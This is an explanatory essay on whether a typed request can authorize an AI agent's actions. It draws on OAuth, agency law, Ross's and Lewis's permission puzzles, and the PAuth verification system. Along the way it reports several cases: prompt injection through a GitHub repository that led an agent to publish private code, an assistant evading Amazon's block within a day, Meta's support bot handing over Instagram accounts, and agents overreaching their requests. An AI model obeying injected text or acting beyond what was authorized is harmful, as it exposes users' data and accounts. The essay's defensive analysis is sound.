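# Can a Natural-Language Request Authorize an AI Agent's Actions?

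## Requests, permissions and the gap between them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions for a user. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it by running other software, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or move money. Older software rarely left much doubt about what its user had permitted. Someone filling in a bank's transfer form enters the payee and the amount, then presses the button. An agent has to decide which actions a request calls for, and some systems now treat the request as permission for those actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 permission systems for agents. Five of them never ask the user to state permissions and instead predict them from context, which typically includes the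 request.

### Agents and tool calls

Agents act through tools, which are programs that a developer has made available to the model, such as an email client, a database or a payment service. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pattern as a model that calls tools in a loop. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of some event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent makes separate tool calls to search the mailbox, open the messages it finds and write the file.

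The model receives the request along with a description of every available tool, and writes a structured call that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient, amount or file name. Surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next call. An operation is a tool together with its exact arguments, such as "transfer $100 to Bob", rather than the general ability to make transfers.

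Nobody fixes the sequence of calls beforehand, and this matters for permission. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) imagine an assistant preparing a report from a set of approved records. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which gives them to another company. The user gets a report either way, but a user who would accept local processing might well object to the hosted service, and the request may not mention the difference.

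### Why agents hold more power than a task needs

A tool call that accesses somebody's mailbox or bank account needs a credential, and on today's web that credential often comes from a standard called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. OAuth lets her allow this without giving the printing service her password, which would open her whole account. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, where she approves the access, and the printing service receives an access token, a string of characters that represents limited powers for a limited time. These powers are expressed as scopes, which are short labels that the server defines. A typical scope names little more than a kind of action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli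 and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope such as "email.send" does not encode the recipient, the limits on content or the task the email is meant to serve.

An agent's static permissions are everything its credentials allow it to do, regardless of the current task. They usually go far beyond what the task requires. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. If the user connects it with one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (roughly, every project) that the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

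This breaks the principle of least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, because a program that goes wrong can only do harm with the privileges it has. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

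Few organizations follow the rule. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, so the habit of granting excess permissions did not start with them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: companies settled for permissions by job role because no one could reissue a person's permissions for every task.

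Spare permissions matter partly because agents often use them. Parkinson and colleagues report a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases where a weaker one would have been enough.

A narrower token would work for the GitHub summary, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point with a request to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a similar site). The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, and should have access to nothing else. Nobody could have drawn up that permission before the user typed the request. The main attraction of deriving permissions from requests is that the request itself supplies most of what a system needs to draw up the permission, and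 software can read it immediately.

### What a bank can grant

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mismatch between scopes and tasks with a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The request is clear, but a bank that uses ordinary OAuth scopes can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. The agent can't do the task unless the user agrees, but agreeing gives it general permission to make transfers, and the bank never learns that the user meant a single payment of $100 to Bob. Wording the request better would not help, because the scope has no place for these details.

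Finer scopes help only partly. A scope for "transfers up to $500" still permits a $499 transfer to a stranger. Covering every combination of payee and amount separately would take far too many scopes to be practical. And a scope written in advance can't include an amount that depends on a balance the agent hasn't looked up yet.

OAuth can carry narrower permissions, though. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell define an extension for permissions that plain scopes cannot express, such as a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. The software sends a structured record with the amount, the currency and the payee's account, the user consents to that record, and the bank's servers enforce it. Sharma and colleagues object that even with the extension, each call would need its own scope, which amounts to asking the user to confirm every step. They are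 only partly right, since one consent request can include several records. Details that nobody knows at the start remain a problem, but the extension works for a single payment to a known payee if the bank supports it.

### Identity, static permissions, authorization and wishes

Suppose Alice has connected her agent to her bank account and tells it to transfer $100 to Bob. Someone who asks whether the transfer "has permission" might mean any of four things.

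Authentication establishes who is asking. The bank verifies that the person is Alice and that it issued the token for her account. The agent's static permissions are what the token allows, which here is transfers in general. Authorization for this task is a grant, by someone entitled to give it, that permits a particular action. Alice has authorized one payment of $100 to Bob. She also has wishes that she never typed. She doesn't want to go overdrawn, and she would be glad if the agent noticed her overdue electricity bill and paid that too.

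What a spending limit allows, what a user would want and what she has authorized can all differ. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who says to pay $100 when the spending cap is $500 per transaction. A payment of $499 would respect the cap, but the user has not authorized it. Alice would be pleased if the agent paid her electricity bill, but she has not authorized that either. If she has forgotten that her rent is due tomorrow, the payment to Bob is still authorized, even though she would cancel it if she remembered.

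Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, define intent by the parts of a request that a system can enforce, "rather than a user's unobservable mental state". They still have to separate the request as the user stated it from the system's interpretation of it, because the software checks actions against the interpretation, which can be wrong.

Permission must also come from someone entitled to give it. Zhou and Zhang describe the grant for a task as part of the user's own authority, bounded by the organization's policy. An employee whose company forbids exporting customer records cannot authorize an agent to export them, however clearly they word the request. Permission for one step also does not automatically extend to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not necessarily allowed to send it to anyone.

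In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in untrusted content so that an agent will follow them. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user wrote, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. Parkinson and colleagues mention a case in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent's token was genuine and its static permissions covered these actions, but the user had not authorized them.

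### Three requests

How much a request settles varies a great deal, and three examples mark out the range.

The request "Pay a quarter of my card balance from my bank account", adapted from an example in Sharma and colleagues, is precise. It specifies the payee and the source of the money, and although it gives no dollar figure, anyone who knows the balance can calculate it.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of permission checks in its programming agent, gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and it can be stored on the programmer's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent tried to delete branches on the server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a detail that determines which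 action is permitted.

"Do what my manager's email asks" has a different problem. The user wrote the request, but someone else wrote the email that describes the task, and the user may have skimmed it or never opened it.

### Grant, limit or evidence

The question is whether the request itself permits the agent's actions, only limits permissions that someone granted elsewhere, or is merely evidence of what the user would permit.

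Sharma and colleagues treat the request as a grant. In their view, submitting a concrete task authorizes exactly the operations needed to carry it out faithfully, with no separate grant. They call this implicit authorization. Zhu and Wang treat the request as a limit. Their system uses a form of intent-based access control, which derives limits on an agent's actions from the user's request and checks each action against them. A request can narrow the static permissions but never widen them. Anthropic's auto mode comes closest to treating the request as evidence. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, and checks whether the user authorized the action. It does not approve an action merely because the action is related to the user's goal.

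These views lead to different outcomes for Alice's $100 payment. Suppose she has never given her agent the power to make transfers. If a request is a grant, her sentence is enough and the bank should accept the payment. If a request is only a limit, the agent has no transfer permission for it to narrow, and the payment fails. If a request is evidence, hers is strong evidence that she would agree to this payment, but a message she sent an hour earlier saying "no payments until Friday" would count against it, and someone or something would have to weigh the two.

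They also differ in what happens when the software misreads her request, say by picking the wrong Bob from her contacts. If the request is the grant, no other permission is needed, so the wrong payment goes through unless a general bank rule stops it. If the request is a limit, the static permissions still apply, but a token that can pay anyone can pay the wrong Bob. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a bad interpretation can stay inside the static permissions and still exceed what the user asked for. If the request is evidence, a system can at least judge it too weak to justify the action. Anthropic gives that kind of reason for blocking the branch deletion, saying that the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

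## When asking someone to act gives them permission

Courts have often had to decide whether a person who was asked to do something had permission to do more than the requester expected. They apply the law of agency, in which an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main American rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its restatements are not statutes, but American courts often follow them.

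### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe, when they act, that the principal wants them to act that way. The belief must be based on the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct that express what the principal wants. A wish that the principal never expressed, such as Alice's wish about her electricity bill, doesn't give the agent actual authority.

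Section 2.02 sets how far the authority extends. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, reproduces it in full. An agent may do what the principal's words designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal. If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in a special sense, that sense governs. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty.

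A driver hired to take a package across the country can therefore buy gasoline at the principal's expense, even if nobody mentioned gasoline, but can't sell the principal's house to pay for the trip. Open Casebook gives the less obvious example of Paul, who hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam can sign a purchase agreement for him. But if the seller is an old enemy from junior high school who adds a clause sending Paul's claims about being bullied there to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign. In a 2018 case, a court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form.

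Paul wanted Adam to sign a contract, but the contents of this one put it outside Adam's authority. In the terms used for AI agents, actual authority applies to specific operations, including their contents. Permission to use a "sign" tool would have covered both this contract and the one Paul wanted.

Authority can also end before the task is done. A principal can revoke it by telling the agent, and under section 3.09 it lapses when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Alice asks a human assistant to pay Bob $100, and the assistant then learns that she has already paid him in cash, the assistant should stop and check with her. Although Alice hasn't withdrawn her request, the assistant can no longer reasonably believe that she wants the payment made.

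### Apparent authority and later approval

Two other doctrines, both easy to mistake for permission, can bind a principal to an act he or she never authorized.

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority requires the agent to reasonably believe it is authorized, while apparent authority requires the third party dealing with the agent to reasonably believe so. Both beliefs must trace back to something the principal did. Suppose Alice tells her bank that her assistant handles her payments, but privately tells the assistant to pay nobody more than $100. If the assistant sends someone $400, the bank may be entitled to treat the payment as hers, even though the assistant disobeyed her.

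An AI agent's credentials work rather like Alice's message to the bank. A bank that honors a valid token may be blameless whether or not Alice authorized the payment.

Ratification is approval after the fact. In *Ratification*, DeMott describes it as the principal's one-sided agreement to be bound by an earlier unauthorized act, as if the agent had had actual authority. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement, calls the doctrine "somewhat ragged" as theory. Ratification also requires more than silence. Under *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, the principal must consciously decide to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events.

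So if Alice finds that her agent paid the electricity bill and says "good, thanks", she has accepted the payment, but her original request still didn't authorize it. Developers would make a worse mistake if they counted an action as authorized because no user complained, since some users won't have noticed it.

### Ross's paradox

The Restatement test relies heavily on what a reasonable person would understand. A program that instead used logic to work out what else a request permits would face a serious obstacle, which the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described in 1941.

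Instructions are neither true nor false, so the usual definition of logical consequence doesn't apply to them. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, describes a common substitute, in which a second instruction follows from a first if doing what the first calls for always satisfies the second. By this definition, "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter," because anyone who posts the letter satisfies both. But a person who received only the second instruction could satisfy it by burning the letter.

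The paradox also arises for duties and permissions. Lindström (2007), in *Ross' paradox*, derives it from a principle of standard logics of obligation: if someone ought to do *a*, and whoever does *a* necessarily also does *b*, then that person ought to do *b*. Someone who ought to post the letter therefore ought to post it or burn it, and presumably may post it or burn it. Danielsson (2008) discusses the step that leads to the problem, from "you may post it or burn it" to "you may burn it". This step seems harmless because "you may have tea or coffee" normally lets a guest choose either. But if both the principle and this step are valid, a duty to post a letter implies permission to burn it, and the same reasoning would yield permission to do anything else.

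Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Vranas thinks intuitions about the move from "post it" to "post it or burn it" conflict irreparably, because people have two standards of validity in mind and the inference meets only the weaker one. On Lindström's view, as Danielsson describes it, the usual logic holds and the derived instruction is correct but misleading. The oddity comes from conversation, where a speaker should give as much relevant information as possible, and so should not say "you ought to do *a* or *b*" unless both are allowed.

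Designers of a permission system don't need to settle this, but they can make the same mistake. A request can entail a looser description of the task without permitting every action that fits the description. For example, "Send the report to Dana" entails "send the report to someone", but a program that checked outgoing emails against the second sentence would let the report go to a competitor.

### What exactly becomes permissible

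In *A Problem about Permission*, David Lewis (1975) imagines a game between a master, who issues commands and permissions, and a servant (Lewis's word is "Slave"), who tries to stay within them. At any moment, only some possible courses of events, which philosophers call worlds, are permissible. Lewis calls these the sphere of permissibility and asks how the sphere changes when the master speaks.

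The effect of a command is easy to define. Let *P* be the sphere before the master speaks, and let *E* be the set of worlds in which the servant does what the master commands. The new sphere is *P* ∩ *E*, the worlds that belong to both, so a command only removes worlds from the sphere.

Lewis shows that the obvious counterpart for permissions, *P* ∪ *E*, permits far too much, because it adds every world in which the permitted thing happens. In his example, a servant has orders to carry rocks every day and to leave the master's wine alone. The master then tells him he may take Friday off. Under the union rule, the servant may now spend Friday drinking in the wine cellar, since that is one way of not working on Friday. He may also take Saturday off, because the rule adds worlds in which he works on neither day. Everyone understands that the master allowed neither, though he didn't mention wine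 or Saturday when he gave the permission.

So a permission adds some of the worlds in *E*, and Lewis looks for a rule that picks them out. He considers five and finds each wanting:

- Add as little as possible. But the smallest addition is a single world, and a real holiday leaves the servant some choice about how to spend it.
- Add the worlds most like those already permissible. Since the servant has been carrying rocks, that seems to select a Friday lifting weights in a gymnasium.
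- Add the worlds that were closest to being permissible before. Lewis thinks this may be right, but it only restates the problem, because nobody has explained what makes one forbidden world closer than another.
- Add the worlds that serve the master's purposes. If the servant knows those purposes well enough to apply the rule, he hardly needs the master's orders, and if he doesn't, he can't tell what he may do.
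- Write the existing orders as a list and strike out whichever conflicts with the new permission. This works if the list has one entry for each day. If it has one entry for all mornings and another for all afternoons, both conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out frees Saturday too.

The last two are the most relevant to AI agents. Software often stores permissions as lists of rules, and Lewis's example shows that two lists that forbid exactly the same things can give different results once someone makes an exception. Lewis concedes that a servant might know enough about purposes to interpret permissions but too little to do without orders, though he doubts that the game works only in that case. Still, human assistants seem to manage with such partial knowledge most of the time. Section 2.02 relies on their ability to do so, since it directs them to consider the principal's objectives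 as well as the words.

Lewis does not expect any rule to settle every case. He borrows an example from Thomas Cornides in which a child may play only after doing homework and may watch television only if the child plays. A parent then says the child may watch television without doing the homework. Lewis thinks it could remain unclear whether the child may also skip playing, even to someone who knew everything relevant about the family. Decades later, in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, Yablo still treated Lewis's puzzle as a problem that a theory of permission has to solve.

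In Lewis's game, commands only shrink the sphere of what is permitted, so a master who commands something not yet permitted leaves the servant with no permissible course. Lewis's remedy is for the master to permit the thing first and then command it. He adds that, to save this step, the players could treat every such command as if a tacit permission came before it, but he dismisses this as a "frill".

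People disagree about whether a request to an AI agent tacitly permits the task or only limits what the agent may do. If it does give permission, that permission covers only some of the ways to do the task, and the agent still has to work out which.

### The means principle

The case for reading permission into a request usually rests on a simple thought, that anyone who wants a result must accept what it takes to get it. Set out as an argument, with A as the person who asks and B as the helper, it goes:

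1. A asks B to bring about E.
2. B cannot bring about E without doing M.
3. So A permits B to do M.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if people who ask for a result permit everything it requires. This assumption, the means principle, is plainly right for the driver and the gasoline.

The principle that permission for an end E extends to any necessary means M is even a theorem in Lewis's game, once we assume the tacit permission. E is permitted if at least one world that is both permissible and still possible contains E. If every possible world that contains E also contains M, then that permissible world contains M, so M is permitted too. But the proof shows only that M is permissible in some world where it leads to E. An agent that must open a mailbox to find an invoice may open it for that purpose. It doesn't follow that the agent may read the rest of the mail afterwards.

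Suppose Alice asks a friend to get her a particular book tonight. The shops and libraries have closed, and the only copy within reach is in the house of a neighbor who is away, so the friend can't get the book tonight without stealing it. Both premises are true, so the means principle implies that Alice has permitted a theft.

Almost nobody would accept this, and the simplest explanation is that Alice didn't know what her request involved and assumed there was an honest way to get the book. A reasonable friend would take her to be asking for the book only if he can get it properly, and would tell her that he can't. People can reason from ends to means, but they can also reason from means to ends. If A would not agree to M, and E requires M, then she doesn't want E on these terms. The premises of the means principle don't settle which way to reason. That depends on what A would say about M,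 which she may never have thought about.

Suppose the friend does call, and Alice tells him to break in. Then the conclusion is true, because she has permitted the theft. But the book belongs to the neighbor, who hasn't agreed to anything. Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent's duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones, so the friend is free to refuse. If he goes ahead, he is liable for what he does. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) adds that a principal who authorizes a wrong, for example by hiring someone to fight another person, is also liable for it, so the neighbor could sue Alice too.

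### When there are several ways to do it

A more common difficulty than theft arises when M is only one of several ways to do what was asked. If the bookshop is open, the friend can buy the book new, borrow it from a colleague or order a used copy by courier. He doesn't need any particular one of these, so premise 2 is false of each, and he can't use the means principle to show that any one of them is permitted. At most, the principle implies that Alice permits him to buy or borrow or order the book. To conclude that he may order it by courier, at whatever price, he would need the same inference that leads from "post it or burn it" to "you may burn it".

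Loosening premise 2 so that M need only be enough to bring about E would be much worse. Stealing the neighbor's copy would also get the book, so Alice would then have permitted the theft even with the bookshop open next door.

The principle permits hardly any operations if we read "cannot bring about E without M" strictly. An agent that has to buy a book must make some purchase, but it doesn't have to buy this copy from this seller with this card. The more exactly someone describes an action, the less likely it is to be the only way to bring about E. A broad description such as "make a purchase" may pass the necessity test, but it also covers purchases that Alice would never accept.

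The words "or incidental" in section 2.02 extend the agent's authority to acts that aren't strictly necessary. The driver doesn't need to fill up at any particular gas station, but the section covers his choice because a reasonable driver would think the principal is content to leave it to him. People usually want what their plans require, so necessity is good evidence that the principal wants something done, but the test is still what the agent can reasonably believe. The driver couldn't reasonably believe that the principal would want him to fill up at a station charging ten times the normal price, even though it would also supply the gas he needs.

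### Authority the requester does not have

The theft showed that A's agreement isn't enough if M affects something that A has no right to dispose of. Under section 3.04 of the Restatement, individuals can act as principals only if they would have the legal capacity to do the act in person, and some acts can't be delegated at all. Capacity in this sense is about matters like age and mental competence. The condition that an AI agent's user needs to meet is broader, and takes in ownership, company rules and the rights of other people. A more defensible principle would be that A's request for E authorizes B to do M if

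- B can reasonably believe, from A's words and the circumstances, that A wants M done for the sake of E;
- A is entitled to do M and to leave it to B; and
- A has not withdrawn the request, and nothing B has learned shows that A would no longer agree.

This gives up the main advantage of the means principle, that a program could apply it without judging what anyone would want. It also requires facts that can't be learned from the request. Two disputes from 2026 show how much can depend on what the requester is entitled to do.

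#### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. Judge Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Shoppers wanted the assistant to use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon objected. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it, Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours.

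Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Amazon could rely on the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. As the law firm Jones Day summarizes it in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 the district court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered it to stop.

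On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. Smith reasoned that the statute applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's own servers never connect to Amazon's. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable as accomplices to the access.

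The judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they didn't decide whether the shopper's permission outweighs the site's refusal. Smith limited the holding to the facts on record and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the decision, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on September 10. Amazon then changed its approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. It had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying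 that access by an unauthorized AI agent violates the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

The contract argument fits the question about authority better than the hacking claim did. A shopper is clearly entitled to buy a book through her own account. Her right to have software buy it for her depends on the terms she agreed to when she opened the account, and on whether a court will enforce them. If Amazon is right, shopping there is something like an act the customer can't delegate, at least to software that Amazon has refused. Her request to Comet would then still be a real permission, since she wants the purchase made, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to authorize Comet to make it.

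#### Meta's support bot

At the end of May 2026, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts began circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to add an email address to an existing account as part of a password reset. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reported that the assistant changed the address without any verification, which let the attacker set a new password. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, the hijacked accounts included a dormant Obama White House account and that of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta announced a fix on June 1, but The Next Web noted that more users reported losing their accounts the next day. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram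 accounts, company confirms* later reported that Meta had acknowledged the flaw and that it was fixed.

The means principle correctly implies that the hacker permitted the bot to change the account's records, because he asked for a new address on the account and the bot couldn't provide it without changing them. But his permission was not enough, because the bot needed permission from the account's owner.

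A better reading of the request would not have helped, because the real owner, locked out of an old email account, might have typed the same sentence. Apparent authority doesn't make the transaction valid either, since any belief that the hacker could speak for the owner would have to be based on something the owner did, and the owner had done nothing. The missing step was authentication, which has to come from outside the request.

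### Where the comparison with human agents fails

All these rules were made for people. Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which both agree and the agent takes on duties. Human agents must be loyal to the principal, keep the principal's confidences and stay within their authority, and the principal can sue them if they break these duties. Software does not agree to anything or owe anyone duties, and it has no money to pay damages and no reputation of its own to lose.

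This weakens the test for actual authority. Section 2.02 can leave so much to the agent's reasonable understanding partly because an agent who interprets instructions disloyally or carelessly faces consequences. A reasonable agent also interprets instructions in light of the duty of loyalty. An AI agent may well interpret a request as a loyal assistant would if its developers have trained it well, but the law gives it no reason of its own to do so, and someone else has to be responsible for its interpretation.

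It remains unsettled who is responsible for an AI assistant's actions. When a human agent exceeds his authority, the law can often treat the act as his and not the principal's. If the assistant is only a tool, it can't be blamed as an agent, and responsibility falls on the user, the developer or both. Amazon argued that the assistant's autonomous actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it. Smith rejected this argument under the hacking statute, but left open whether the answer would change if Perplexity had more control, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other kinds of cases, including tort.

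Ratification has a similar gap. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a lawsuit over an advertising text message, in which the court applied the rule that a company cannot ratify an act by someone who was not acting as its agent. If software can't legally be an agent, a user who approves its mistake afterwards isn't strictly ratifying it, though a court might well reach the same result by treating the act as the user's own.

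The comparison still partly holds. Section 3.05 allows any person to act for another, and the agent's own capacity affects only the duties and liabilities that the agent takes on. A parent can send a young child to buy milk, and the shop can treat the sale as the parent's, even though nobody would hold the child liable for buying the wrong kind. So even a person can have the power to act for someone without being fully answerable for it. What the parent asked for, and whether the money was the parent's to spend, don't depend on whether a child or a machine runs the errand.

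## The view that a request authorizes whatever it takes to carry it out

A person running an errand can judge what the requester would accept, and the law relies heavily on that judgment. Some security researchers think software can often work without it. Sharma and colleagues have built a system called PAuth on the principle of implicit authorization, meaning that the request itself grants permission. This idea is older than AI agents and was first applied mostly to mouse clicks.

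### Permission by pointing

Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, distinguishes two ways to keep a program within limits its user would accept. In security by admonition, the program has broad powers, and the computer warns the user or asks for confirmation before something risky happens. In security by designation, the program starts with almost no powers, and the user extends them while telling it what to do.

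Opening a file shows the difference. On the systems of the time, a user picked a file in a dialog box, and the application received the file's name and opened it using a general power to open anything in the user's account. Yee proposed that the dialog box, which belongs to the operating system, should instead give the application a "file handle" that opens only that file. The user would see the same dialog and make the same click, but a malicious application could no longer read files the user had not picked. A similar handle for email would let a program write only to people the user selected from the address book, which would have prevented the email worms of the period from mailing themselves to new victims.

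This proposal comes from capability systems, which Mark Miller and others developed. In these systems, a reference to an object includes permission to use it, so a program without a reference to a file cannot request that file.

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the approach from files to cameras, location, contacts and other things a user owns. They designed buttons called access control gadgets, which an application can place on its page but only trusted system software can draw and control. Clicking the camera gadget lets the application receive one picture. The system takes the picture immediately, so the application can't save the permission until the camera points at something else.

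Much of the design is meant to ensure that users see what they are authorizing when they click. An application can't draw over a gadget or fake a click on it. A gadget also stays inactive until it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which stops an application from moving one under a user's finger just before a tap. The user can also schedule recurring jobs through a gadget, such as a monthly text message about the rent. Only 5% of the popular Android applications that Roesner and colleagues examined needed permanent access to anything.

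They also allowed for spoken commands. A user could say "Take a picture" and thereby permit the application in use to take one. The words grant permission only because the camera software has registered that exact phrase, so the system can recognize it without working out what the speaker wants.

Requests to agents are harder to interpret than clicks. When a user clicks on an object, the software that drew it on the screen has a record of exactly which object it is. An agent has only the user's description, which can fit several things or nothing yet. "The March invoice" may fit two files, and "the cheapest flight next week" fits whichever flight is cheapest when someone checks.

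A one-sentence request can also require a dozen operations. Roesner and colleagues let a single click grant two permissions together, such as camera and location access for a geotagged photo, but only in combinations from a fixed list. An application that could define its own combinations could put every permission behind one button. A typical request to an agent requires a combination of permissions that no one has reviewed in advance.

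Clicks can also be ambiguous. People double-clicked email attachments to read them, but if the attachment was a program, double-clicking ran it. As Yee observes, the user had no way to specify viewing or running, so the computer had to guess. The click identified the file but not what the user wanted done with it. Designation therefore works best when the user's action in the interface can mean only one thing. To give sentences the same role, a system has to turn each one into something about as definite as a click on a camera button.

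### How PAuth checks a payment

PAuth attempts to apply this view to tasks that run across several online services. Sharma and colleagues compare it to buying a house through an escrow company, which holds the money and makes the payments required by the purchase contract. If the inspection passes, the company pays the inspector, and at closing it pays the seller. Nobody asks the buyer whether the company may make these payments, because the contract the buyer signed implies each one. After closing, the contract permits no further payments. In PAuth, the signed task corresponds to the contract and the agent to the escrow company, but the services don't trust the agent, so each service independently checks the agent's calls against the task.

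In the main example, a user asks her agent to check the balance on her Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from her Chase bank account.

1. The user signs the text of the task. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the text. The agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase and can't alter it on the way.
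2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program can call tools, store values, do basic arithmetic and test conditions. It has no loops, and nobody ever runs it. The model receives only the task and a description of the tools, so an attacker can't reach it by hiding instructions in an email or a web page. If the output breaks the rules of the restricted language, the server tries twice more and then authorizes nothing.
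3. Ordinary software, with no language model, reduces the program to the parts that determine one particular call. The result is what Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice defines *b* as the balance that Citi reports for this user, requires that *b* > 1000, and expects a transfer of *b*/4 from her Chase account to her Citi card.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns the number 1200 in an "envelope", a signed record that pairs the value with the expression that produced it, here a call to Citi's balance tool for this user. The agent can't make up a balance, because it can't produce Citi's signature.
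5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to the card and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, sets *b* to 1200, confirms that 1200 > 1000, works out that 1200/4 = 300, and accepts the payment.

If planted instructions lead the agent to request $301 instead, the amount doesn't match, so Chase asks the user whether she wants to transfer $301 to her card. Chase also asks her if the agent requests $300 for someone called John. PAuth never forbids a call by itself, and "blocked" in its results always means that the user is asked.

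In general, a slice contains a condition *g* and one expression *e*ᵢ for each argument of the call. Let *s* be the values in the signed envelopes. The server accepts a call with arguments *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ only if *g*(*s*) is true and *v*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ(*s*) for every *i*. No model takes part in this check, so software has to interpret the user's words only during the translation in step 2.

The method can authorize an amount that nobody knew when the user made the request, which a permission that has to state its amount in advance could not do. In another example, a user wants the cheapest item in a shop for under $80, and the agent must pay by bank transfer. The bank's slice takes the amount from the cart total, which the shop signs, and requires that the agent found an item within the budget and added it to the cart.

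### The main test

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench. Most of its tasks come from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated jobs involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They added five shopping tasks and filled in details missing from the original requests, such as the new amount for a rent payment update and the start and end times for a calendar reminder to book a table.

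PAuth accepted all 100 of these fully specified tasks without asking the user anything, though it had accepted fewer with the original wording. It also blocked all 634 calls that the researchers made to deviate from the tasks. Some of these calls changed an amount or a recipient, some used a tool that the task didn't call for, and others skipped a condition. The results were the same on AgentDojo's own software and on OpenClaw, an agent program that users run themselves, with each service on a separate server.

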